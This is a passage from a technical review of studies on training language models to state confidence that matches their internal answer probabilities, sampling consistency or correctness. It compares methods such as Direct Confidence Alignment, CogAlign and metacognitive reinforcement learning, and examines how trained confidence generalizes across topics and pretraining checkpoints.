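Damani and colleagues tested whether the stated numbers agree with each other. When the model analysed the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. When it gave several incompatible answers to a HotpotQA question, its average confidences in them added up to about 1, as probabilities should, but on other datasets the sum was often higher. A model can pass both tests without being faithful. For example, it might consistently state 0.6 for York and 0.4 for Glasgow, but answer York in 95% of samples and Glasgow in the rest. Its stated confidence would then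 differ from its answer consistency by 0.35 for each answer.

Guo and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and found that the correlation between stated confidence and the share of correct answers rose from 0.18 to 0.52 after training. This result again concerns correctness. Testing whether training made stated confidence less faithful to the model's internal probabilities on confident errors would require comparing it with how often the model repeats the same answer.

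## Training stated confidence on internal signals

A model can be trained to state confidence that matches an internal signal. A good faithfulness score after such training is weaker evidence if the training labels could change along with the model, if stating the same number every time would have matched the signal, or if the only test used the same signal that produced the labels.

### Answer probability

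Zhang and colleagues applied their method, Direct Confidence Alignment, to three models answering multiple-choice questions. The method replaces the confidence stated in a model's response with the probability the model assigned to its answer. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour the edited response over the original.

The 9,348 training questions came from CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers tested the models on other questions from these datasets and on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives averages over all four datasets. The gap is the average absolute difference between stated confidence and answer probability, in percentage points.

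| Model | Gap | Rank correlation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 → 5.0 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 74.4 → 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 → 48.9 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 52.1 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 → 44.0 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 45.8 → 56.3 |

Only Gemma became more faithful. The gap between its stated confidence and its answer probabilities also roughly halved on the two datasets not used in training, from 9.9 to 5.1 points on OpenBookQA and from 10.7 to 5.1 on TruthfulQA. But before training, its stated confidence and answer probabilities were already mostly between 90% and 100%, so most of the preferred numbers were also in that range. Zhang and colleagues warn that training may have reinforced this tendency and that part of the gain may be a collapse toward high confidence. If a model's answer probabilities average 95%, stating 100% every time gives a gap of 5 points.

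The correlation between the two measures rose slightly for Gemma, whereas a complete collapse would have left none, so some of the improvement is probably real. Comparing the trained model with the best constant would show how much. Gemma's faithful reports were still inaccurate. On TruthfulQA, it mostly stated confidence of 90% or more but answered 61% of the questions correctly.

In the other two models, stated confidence and answer probability moved in opposite directions. Mistral came to state a confidence between 40% and 50% for most questions, while more of its answer probabilities rose to between 75% and 100%. Llama's stated confidence shifted below 50%, while its answer probabilities shifted mostly above 50%. The researchers had computed the labels only once, before training, and the models' answer probabilities then changed during training. Even a model that had learned its labels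 perfectly would therefore have stated its old probabilities instead of its current ones.

The training objective may explain why stated confidence fell so far. Let $x$ be the question, $a$ the letter, $s$ the percentage the model originally stated, and $t$ its replacement. DPO compares the model being trained, $\pi$, with the original model, $\pi_0$, and tries to raise the quantity

$$h = \ln\frac{\pi(a,t\mid x)}{\pi_0(a,t\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(a,s\mid x)}{\pi_0(a,s\mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi(t\mid x,a)}{\pi_0(t\mid x,a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(s\mid x,a)}{\pi_0(s\mid x,a)}.$$

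Training can raise $h$ by making $s$ less likely, without making $t$ the number that the model writes. If $s$ is 90 and $t$ is 60, training can raise $h$ by lowering the probability of "90", and the freed probability can go to "45" instead of "60". A model trained mostly on pairs in which the lower number is preferred could learn to state low numbers. This explanation fits the results for Mistral and Llama, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

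Both responses in a pair contain the same letter, so the letter's probability cancels out of $h$. The objective therefore doesn't directly train the model to change its answers, yet accuracy fell by 12 points for Mistral on TruthfulQA and rose by 17 points for Llama on OpenBookQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the training pairs could have lowered accuracy. This explanation is weak because the letter's probability cancels out, and it can't account for Llama's gain. More likely, the updates to stated confidence also changed weights that the models use to answer.

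After training meant to make its reports faithful, Mistral reported confidence of 40% to 50%. On MMLU and CosmosQA, its average confidence was by coincidence close to its accuracy (49% and 54%) but far from its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness only against answer probability, so it is unknown whether Gemma's reports also moved closer to its answer consistency.

### Answer consistency

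Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, set out to train Gemma 3 4B on the agreement among its own answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to write its most frequent answer followed by a confidence. The confidence label rose with the number of correct samples, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, this label measures accuracy rather than self-consistency, since ten identical wrong answers get a label of 5%.

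In the preregistered experiment, however, the label was in effect a measure of consistency. The experiment included only the 1,107 questions for which the most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. On these questions, the share of correct samples equals the share that agree with the most frequent answer. Selecting the questions still required an answer key.

This experiment failed. On 1,000 held-out questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The share of confidence reports near the top of the scale, already 97.7%, rose to 98.4%. Under the decision rules Cacioli had set in advance, the project was supposed to stop.

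The failure came from the labels, 87% of which were a confidence of 95%, because the model had answered 963 of the 1,107 questions correctly in all ten samples. Always writing 95% was therefore close to the best possible strategy, and the training text contained hardly any examples of doubt for the model to learn from.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This follow-up was exploratory because Cacioli chose it after seeing the first result. Removing the filter also changed the kind of target, because most of the 893 added questions were labelled 5% for having wrong answers, however often the model repeated those answers. The result is therefore evidence about training on correctness. Labelling all 2,000 questions with the frequency of the model's most common answer, right or wrong, would have tested consistency itself, but Cacioli did not do this.

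The second model had an AUROC of 0.774 on the held-out questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence labels shuffled, had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each label to its question. The trained confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the entropy of the first answer token (0.701), though not quite as well as a linear probe of the original model's last layer (0.805).

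The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It got 77.1% of the answers right when it stated 95% and 22.3% when it stated 5%, so its stated confidence was off by about 17 or 18 points in both cases. The earlier analysis of fine-tuning on right-or-wrong labels predicts this pattern, since about 85% of the labels here were at one of the two extremes.

Cacioli describes the result as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single report, with a loss of about a quarter. This comparison is misleading because the ten-sample signal is a count of correct answers, which can only be calculated with the answer key. A model reporting its confidence without the key should not be expected to come near 0.999.

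Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as in the first experiment. Since the first training set contained only correct answers, the wrong answers added in the second can't be the main reason for the drop. On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. However, the trained model wrote its answers in a new format that had to be read by a different program, and the shuffled control produced readable answers to only 66 of 498 questions. Cacioli regards the accuracy gain as suggestive and in need of replication.

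Both experiments used frozen labels, and neither tested faithfulness. Cacioli compared stated confidence only with correctness, so the results don't show whether the trained model states lower confidence when its sampled answers disagree, or only when a question resembles those it tends to get wrong.

### Sampling frequencies adjusted to accuracy

Uncertainty distillation also starts from repeated sampling, but corrects the answer frequencies before using them as labels. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes how often each one occurs. It then uses graded answers to fit a curve that converts each frequency into a rate of correct answers, and divides these rates into five verbal levels from "very low" to "very high". The model learns to write the appropriate level after its answer.

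If answers that make up 90% of a question's samples are right 60% of the time, each of them gets a label of 60%. A confident error therefore gets the same label as a reliably known answer with the same frequency. As with a correctness probe, the target is mixed because the input is internal but the conversion depends on an answer key. The curve cannot fall as frequency rises, so it keeps the order of the frequencies, apart from creating ties, and correctness determines only their scale.

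The conversion should thus have little effect on how well the labels rank answers. Yet for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about social situations, AUROC was 0.78 after training on converted frequencies and 0.68 after training on raw ones. The division into five levels may explain the gap. If most raw frequencies are near 1, most answers fall into the top level and training includes few examples of the other levels. Converting the frequencies before the division spreads the labels out, as removing the filter did for Cacioli.

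The labels come from the original model and remain fixed. A model that always reported the same confidence could not have produced these AUROCs. Comparing the reports with raw sampling frequencies would not be a fair test of faithfulness, because the training deliberately makes the reports differ from those frequencies wherever the model is overconfident.

### CogAlign

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that the share of correct samples misses differences in what a model believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times seems to hold a false belief, while one that gives ten different wrong answers is guessing, and both have an empirical accuracy of 0. Their training method, CogAlign, uses a label called CogConf that also takes account of how the wrong answers are spread. If $A$ is the share of correct answers among $N$ samples, the label is

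$$
\text{CogConf} =
\begin{cases}
\lambda\,(1-u)\left(1 - \dfrac{H}{\log N}\right) & \text{if } A = 0,\\[2ex]
A + \lambda\,(1-A)\,\dfrac{H'}{\log N} & \text{if } A > 0.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $u$ is the share of samples in which the model declines to answer, and $H$ is the entropy of the wrong answers after grouping them by meaning. $H'$ is the same entropy with refusals counted as one more kind of wrong answer. The researchers use $N = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.25$.

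CogConf is mostly empirical accuracy, although Li and colleagues call it an internal signal. The label for a confident error can't exceed 0.25, even when all ten samples give the same wrong answer. The second line of the formula raises the label when the wrong answers are scattered, on the reasoning that the model can settle on a correct answer more easily when no single wrong answer is common.

Combining these two rules produces some odd labels. Ten identical wrong answers get a label of 0.25, but replacing one with a correct answer lowers the label to 0.10. Ten different wrong answers get 0, and a single correct answer in place of one of them, possibly reached by chance, raises the label to 0.31.

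CogAlign trains the model by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - \text{CogConf}\rvert + 0.25\,c,$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part has the same target for every answer to a question, so it gives the model no reason to state more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It also uses absolute error, whose average is lowest at the median of the target. Suppose 60% of the questions in a group that looks alike to the model have a label of 1, and the rest have a label of 0.25. The best report is then 1, although the average label is 0.70. Squared error would have favoured 0.70.

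Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, then tested them on these datasets and four others. They also trained versions that differed only in the label, using either empirical accuracy or a label based on semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, whether or not they are correct. The table gives averages over the two training datasets and the four new ones, with ECE in percentage points and AUROC in percent.

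| Training label | Llama ECE, familiar | Llama ECE, new | Llama AUROC, new | Mistral ECE, familiar | Mistral ECE, new | Mistral AUROC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.5 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 27.3 | 23.4 | 57.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.5 | 9.1 | 64.3 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Empirical accuracy | 10.2 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 66.7 |
| CogConf | 7.5 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 69.2 |

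CogConf gave the best averages throughout, and accuracy stayed within about two points of its original level. Surprisingly, the semantic entropy label did nearly as well as empirical accuracy in Llama and only a little worse in Mistral, even though it is computed without checking whether answers are correct. The reward still included a small bonus for correct answers, but this didn't depend on the stated confidence. The models' answers to these questions apparently varied more where they were more often wrong, so a label based only on variation carried much of the same information as one based on accuracy. This wouldn't hold for questions where a model consistently gave the same wrong answer, and the averages don't show how common those were.

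In Li and colleagues' tests, models trained with Rewarding Doubt, the correctness-based method described earlier, had an average ECE of 9.5 points and an average AUROC of 64.5% on the new datasets. Training on either simpler label gave about equally good results. A model that always stated the same confidence could have matched CogAlign's ECE on a single dataset if that confidence equaled the model's accuracy there, but its AUROC would have been 50%.

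Li and colleagues argue that CogConf measures internal belief because it predicts correctness. Its AUROC was 0.88 in Llama, compared with 0.85 for empirical accuracy and 0.65 for the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. But computing CogConf requires an answer key, so a high AUROC is no evidence that it reflects anything the model could report.

A second test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researchers compared questions the model always answered correctly with questions on which it gave many different wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the version trained on CogConf stated a confidence of 9.1 for the first group and 5.4 for the second. This gap of 3.7 compares with 1.2 after training on empirical accuracy and 0.7 after training on semantic entropy. However, the test isn't independent of the training target, because the researchers chose the second group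 using the same entropy measure that enters CogConf. They also left out questions with consistent wrong answers, so the test doesn't show whether the trained model treats confident errors like guesses or like knowledge.

The paper's description of ten samples per question "during training" could mean either that the labels are fixed or that they are updated as the model changes. If they are fixed, the model's answer doesn't affect the confidence part of the reward. If they are updated, the model could also increase its reward by making its own answers easier to predict.

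### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward faithfulness, meaning a match between the model's stated and internal confidence. The model states its confidence after every sentence. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from how well the other sampled responses agree with it, then reward stated values close to this estimate. They also give smaller rewards for accuracy, calibration against correctness and use of the required format.

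The new element is a prediction the model makes about itself. After each response, the researchers ask it to estimate how faithful its confidence values were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual figure, $F$, is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the internal estimate. If the model's prediction is $\hat F$, its self-assessment score is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

The training algorithm is again GRPO. When a response is more faithful than its group's average, Liu and colleagues multiply the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness by $1 + Z$. A faithful response therefore counts for more if the model also identified it as faithful.

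Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with consistency estimates inserted as the confidence values. The reinforcement learning used 2,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about entities of varying popularity. To select them, the researchers had the model rate how well its hedging matched its internal confidence, and they kept the questions with the highest and lowest ratings.

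The table gives averages over ten datasets. Faithfulness is measured with a revised version of cMFG, the score that averages faithfulness over levels of internal confidence. The second row shows Liu and colleagues' rerun of Eikema and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes on hedged answers. The Brier score here compares correctness with the model's internal confidence, not its stated confidence.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier, internal | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier, internal |
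|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without $Z$ | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Reinforcement learning with $Z$ | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The full method gave the most faithful reports in both models. The multiplier mattered most in Qwen, where faithfulness without it was 0.75 on PopQA but 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of recognizing hallucinations. $Z$ is usually close to 1, since even a prediction that is off by 0.3 gives a $Z$ of 0.91. The multiplier therefore nearly doubles the weight on above-average faithfulness whether or not the model judges itself well. Removing the multiplier also removes this extra weight, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from self-assessment. A constant multiplier of about 2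 would be a better control.

Faithfulness was similar across tasks, between 0.81 and 0.86 on every dataset for both models. It also averaged at least 0.80 when the researchers replaced PopQA with mathematics problems or either of two other datasets. They present this as generalization from training on a single dataset, but only the reinforcement learning used a single dataset. The earlier fine-tuning stage used 200 questions, with consistency labels, from each of the ten evaluation tasks. Fine-tuning had therefore already trained the models to express faithful confidence on every task in the test, so the results don't show how faithful they would be on a new task.

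The choice of PopQA questions greatly affected Qwen's accuracy. With randomly chosen questions, its faithfulness rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23 even though training rewarded right answers. Its internal Brier score was 0.18, slightly better than with the full method, but only because the model was so often wrong. A constant confidence of 0.23 would also have scored about 0.18.

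The success with Llama has limited value for users, because even a perfectly faithful report of its internal confidence would predict correctness slightly worse than giving one well-chosen number for every question. At an accuracy of 0.41, such a constant has a Brier score of about 0.24, while Llama's internal confidence scored 0.26 after the full training. With Qwen, internal confidence scored 0.19 against about 0.25 for a constant, so faithful reports would help users.

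These changes in the internal Brier score also show that training affected more than the models' stated confidence. Internal confidence was estimated from the model's current samples, so the target could change during training. Training could therefore raise the faithfulness reward by making answers more consistent. The rewards for accuracy and calibration limit this but do not rule it out.

The gains are less likely to come from models always stating the same confidence, because on PopQA stated confidence followed internal confidence at low levels as well as high ones. The original models and those trained on hedged answers did poorly at low levels. The trained models also kept most of their faithfulness when a second language model replaced the numbers with phrases such as "I am fairly certain", with average scores of 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen.

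The main results measure internal confidence by repeated sampling, as the reward did, so a score of 0.84 means that Llama learned to report how much its sampled answers agree. Its stated confidence may not have moved any closer to its token probabilities. In Gani and colleagues' reasoning traces, the language matched a token-based estimate of confidence fairly well but had almost no relation to an estimate based on resampling.

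## What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions and in changed models

Training on graded answers determines what confidence a model should report on the training questions, but not what it will base its confidence on for other questions. In the earlier example, a model that had learned its accuracy in physics and history could report either figure for law questions, or it could use its internal probability for each answer. A September 2026 study by Yax and colleagues tested which of these happens.

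### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

They used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and five sets of multiple-choice questions. One was MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The other four were versions of MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and of a generated arithmetic set, each with either four or ten options. They divided each set by topic, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. They chose the topics so that the models were about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions.

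For each model, the researchers trained a copy to predict, from a question and its options, the probability that the original model assigns to the correct option. The prediction comes from a linear readout at the end of the network rather than from generated text, and small added weight matrices adjust the layers below the readout. The loss is squared error. Training leaves the copy unable to answer questions, so in effect it predicts the probabilities of a frozen original.

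Before training, the percentages the models wrote had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the readout had a correlation of 0.73. The increase reflects both the training and the switch from written numbers to a readout, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the four-option test questions. The last columns come from repeating the experiment with the readout in the middle of the network.

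| Test questions | End readout: accuracy | End readout: consistency | Middle readout: accuracy | Middle readout: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On medical questions, the trained confidence followed answer consistency more closely than accuracy, even though accuracy was the training label. This confidence was high on many questions where the original model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the chance level. On arithmetic, the end readout followed accuracy almost perfectly.

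Most of the other models showed the same pattern. On the medical and academic sets, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, but on the arithmetic sets it was 0.27 higher.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included multiplication by longer numbers as well as one-digit addition and subtraction. None of the training questions were as similar to those in the ophthalmology test.

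The researchers tested every trained model on all five test sets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their stated confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency more closely on medical and academic questions. When models were trained on medical or academic questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely on every test set, including arithmetic. The models therefore needed training on graded arithmetic questions to predict their accuracy on arithmetic.

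During training on medical and academic questions, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early and then stayed stable. Confidence began to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions.

### Why a correctness label can teach consistency

The squared error gives a simple reason for this fallback. Let $p_j$ be the original model's probability for option $j$, and let $q_j$ be the chance that option $j$ is correct, given everything the trained copy can tell. The label is the $p_j$ of whichever option is correct, so the best prediction is

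$$\sum_j q_j\,p_j.$$

If the copy has no information about the right answer beyond the original model's probabilities, and those are well calibrated, then $q_j = p_j$ and the best prediction is $\sum_j p_j^2$. This sum depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. With $M$ options, it ranges from $1/M$, when all are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. The minimum for four options, 0.25, matches the floor in the medical results.

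The conclusion also holds when the option probabilities $p_j$ are overconfident, though the scale changes. If the true chance of each option is $t p_j + (1-t)/M$, a mixture of $p_j$ and an even split, the best prediction is $t\sum_j p_j^2 + (1-t)/M$. This still rises with concentration and cannot fall below chance.

In the earlier table of invented questions, the known answer and the confident error both have $\sum_j p_j^2 = 0.94$, but their labels are 0.97 and 0.01. To predict 0.01 for the confident error, the copy would need information that the favoured option is wrong. Yax and colleagues make the same point informally: a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and it may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one.

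Graded examples can supply the missing knowledge on similar questions. The copy might learn which kinds of multiplication the original gets wrong. It might also learn to multiply better than the original, since it trains on about 108,000 arithmetic questions with information about the correct products, and it could then look up how much probability the original gives to the right option. The researchers didn't test whether the trained copy knew the answers, so a correlation of 0.99 on arithmetic doesn't necessarily mean that it knows more about the original model's uncertainty.

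They describe confidence that follows consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. Confidence that follows accuracy resembles third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn from the same record of successes and failures.

Results with the readout in the middle of the network partly support this distinction. The preference for consistency on medical and academic questions was just as large there as at the final layer. So that preference probably doesn't depend on how easy consistency is to compute from the final layer, which directly determines the model's option probabilities. But the preference for accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared with the middle readout.

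### How much of the switch distance explains

Yax and colleagues also measured how far each test question's embedding was, on average, from those of its 100 nearest training questions. For each question, they compared how far the trained confidence was from accuracy with how far it was from consistency. On questions farther from the training data, confidence tended to be closer to consistency relative to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

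This figure is limited evidence for a general law of distance, because 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic. With the middle readout, the correlation fell to 0.07, which the researchers attribute to the loss of accuracy tracking on arithmetic. Much of the original relationship may therefore reflect a difference between arithmetic and the other questions.

The measure of closeness also favours accuracy when a model is guessing. If the original model gives 0.25 to each of four options, its accuracy is 0.25 and its entropy-based consistency is 0. A prediction of 0.25 then counts as a perfect match with accuracy, even if the copy has detected only that the original assigns equal probabilities. Comparing correlations is less sensitive to this difference in scale, so the cross-dataset results are better evidence for the switch.

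On unfamiliar questions, a model trained with a correctness target can report confidence that follows an internal signal more closely than it follows accuracy. If its answers become more scattered on a new subject, its confidence should fall even without training on graded questions from that subject. But it will be about as confident in a firmly held falsehood as in a fact. Whether the calibration gained from correctness labels survives on a new subject may therefore depend on how many confident errors the model makes there.

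So far, the experiment supports this conclusion only for a readout, not for confidence stated in words. A written number also depends on which confidence values the model tends to write, and this tendency limited some of the training methods described earlier. The models were small and stored at reduced precision, and they answered without reasoning. Correlations don't measure the overall level of confidence, so a confidence that rises and falls with consistency could still be too high on every question in a new subject.

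### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

The correlation of 0.94 between trained confidence and a model's own consistency suggests that the copy uses information about the model, but question difficulty could also explain some of it. Many models tend to answer easy questions more consistently than obscure ones, so the predictions of an outside predictor that recognized difficulty would also correlate with consistency. Yax and colleagues did not train one model to predict another's accuracy, so their results don't show how much of the correlation such a predictor would achieve.

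The distance analysis cannot test self-knowledge, because the researchers averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models before comparing them. Averaging removes most of the differences between models that such a test depends on.

Binder, Chua and colleagues had already designed a test with the missing comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model, M1, to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as a response's second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. If M1 relied only on patterns in those examples, M2 should predict M1's behaviour as well as M1 does, especially if M2 is more capable.

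The researchers asked M1 for a property of the response, so it could not simply answer the original prompt. They chose tasks on which models behave differently, trained on six datasets and tested on six others. They also compared each result with always predicting the most common response.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. In the cross-prediction test, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to some facts about themselves. The advantage was limited to simple tasks, and the models did poorly at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories.

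A similar test of confidence would train models A and B to predict A's accuracy, then compare their predictions on new subjects. Repeating this with B's accuracy would control for one model being better at the task. The most informative questions would be those that only one of the models knows the answer to, because shared difficulty cannot explain a difference in confidence on them. For the ten models in the accuracy study, one could first correlate each model's trained confidence with the other models' consistency, which would require no further training. If those correlations were also near 0.94, the result would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

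Two later studies, both cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), raise doubts about how much we can conclude from success on introspection tasks. Singh and colleagues found that models can solve some of these tasks from cues in the input or by detecting that something is unusual. Tang and colleagues found that an accurate report of an internal signal can depend on other information that happens to correlate with it. Training on interventions, which change the signal directly, reduced this dependence. An equivalent experiment for confidence would change a model's consistency while keeping the question the same, and check whether its reported confidence changes to match.

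In a different task, Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo 3 32B's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. The finished base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time. But a linear classifier could locate the change with 98.3% accuracy early in pretraining, when the model's answers were still at chance, and with 37.2% accuracy in an untrained network. The alteration evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could identify the sentence without broad access to its own computation.

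This is a reason not to read too much into a single successful report, though it does not refute the self-prediction results, which concern ordinary behaviour. A model might report its answer consistency well because consistency is easy to read from its activations, and still be unable to report anything about why it prefers an answer.

### When the model's knowledge changes

Binder and colleagues also changed M1 after teaching it to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on another model's behaviour, without telling it how its own behaviour had changed, and found that its predictions still matched its behaviour. Predictions based on a memorized description of the old M1 would not have adapted. Confidence should pass a similar test. If a model learns a fact after its confidence training, it should become more confident about that fact.

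In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (a different group from the developers of CalibSFT) ran such a test in September 2026. They used checkpoints (saved versions) from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. They trained small adapters to make a checkpoint rate an answer from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities. Some adapters learned only from earlier checkpoints and their graded answers. Others learned from fresh labels for the later checkpoints used in the evaluation, but on different questions.

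Ordinary test scores are misleading here because successive checkpoints tend to answer the same questions correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore also used contrast sets, which contain only questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answers correctly. For Olmo 3 7B at 40% and 100% of pretraining, this set contained 753 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions. The later checkpoint answered 527 of them correctly, and the earlier one answered the other 226. Confidence based only on a question's difficulty would be the same for both checkpoints, so it could not be used to identify which one was right.

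The selection makes ordinary confidence values too high or too low, because exactly one answer in each pair is correct. The researchers correct for this by converting the first checkpoint's confidence $p_1$ to

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)},$$

and treating $p_2$ in the same way. Two reports of 0.8, for instance, both become 0.5. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for all questions and for the contrast sets.

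| Source of confidence | Olmo 7B: all | Olmo 7B: contrast | Marin 8B: all | Marin 8B: contrast | Olmo 32B: all | Olmo 32B: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier checkpoint | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Fixed, higher for later checkpoints | 0.530 | 0.627 | 0.547 | 0.783 | 0.548 | 0.712 |
| Current answer consistency, untrained | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.808 |
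| Trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.834 | 0.806 | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Trained on current checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 | 0.901 | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.827 |

The first row shows how well confidence can predict correctness from question difficulty that two checkpoints share. It uses an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, with no information about the later checkpoint or its answers, and still has an AUROC of about 0.83 on the full set. A high AUROC after training on correctness is therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting its own knowledge.

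Fresh labels gave the best results on every contrast set. Old labels sometimes worked poorly, and for Olmo 3 32B they did worse than a fixed rule of trusting the later checkpoint. That rule does well because the later checkpoint is usually right when the two differ. A balanced score removes this advantage by weighting facts gained and facts lost equally. Adapters trained on earlier checkpoints gave the right answer higher confidence in about 61% to 67% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 67% to 69% for adapters trained on fresh labels. Even with fresh labels, the adapters missed many changes in knowledge.

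A contrast set removes question difficulty as an explanation, but a separate model can still judge the answers well if it can answer the questions itself. Wang and colleagues tested a model that Xiao and colleagues had trained to judge other models' answers. On the contrast sets, it matched fresh training for Olmo 3 7B but did worse than fresh training for the two stronger models, whose questions it could answer less often. In another control, an earlier checkpoint judged the later checkpoints' answers. On Jeopardy questions with Marin 8B, its contrast AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.759 when the later checkpoints judged their own answers using the old training. Old training beat both this control and the copied confidence in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

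The advantage of fresh labels largely disappeared when the researchers moved from general trivia to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Adapters trained with old and fresh labels dropped to similarly low performance. This fits the finding that trained confidence tracks accuracy only near the training data. Fresh trivia labels can teach an adapter which trivia questions the current model gets right, but they help little with biomedical ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the adapters had fallen back on answer consistency, because the researchers compared the adapters' confidence only with correctness.

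### Which labels go stale

A label becomes stale when later training changes what it describes. Suppose a model answers the City of Culture question with York in 60% of samples and with Glasgow, the correct answer, in 40%. After more training, it answers Glasgow in 90% and York in 10%. A grade of 0 for York is still correct, because York is still wrong. But the label for the model's empirical accuracy should change from 0.4 to 0.9, and the label for York's share of the answers should change from 0.6 to 0.1.

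If the model had instead replaced York with Liverpool, its accuracy would still be 0.4, but a consistency label of 0.6 for York would be out of date. Internal labels can therefore become out of date even when accuracy doesn't change.

| Label | What makes it stale | What a new label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of one particular answer | No change in the model, though the model may stop giving that answer | New answers and an answer key |
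| Empirical accuracy | A change in how often the model is right | New samples and an answer key |
| Answer probability or consistency | A change in how the model distributes its answers | New probabilities or samples |
| Correctness probe score | A change in the hidden states or in how they relate to correctness | New hidden states, and new grades if the probe no longer fits |

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the first row. They trained a single adapter for use with the weights of several current checkpoints, but gave it graded answers from only one of them. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC on the full set was 0.887, compared with 0.890 when training used every checkpoint's own answers. On the contrast sets, AUROC was 0.768 compared with 0.795, but the balanced score hardly changed. Grades of another checkpoint's answers remained useful as long as training included the current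 weights.

The old adapters must therefore be weaker partly because of what they learned to read from the old model. Still, the features they relied on often survived further pretraining surprisingly well. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, compared with 0.885 for one trained directly on that model. An adapter trained on the finished model reached only 0.671 at the 10% checkpoint. The researchers suggest that features a model develops early tend to persist, whereas an adapter trained late may depend on features that the early model lacks.

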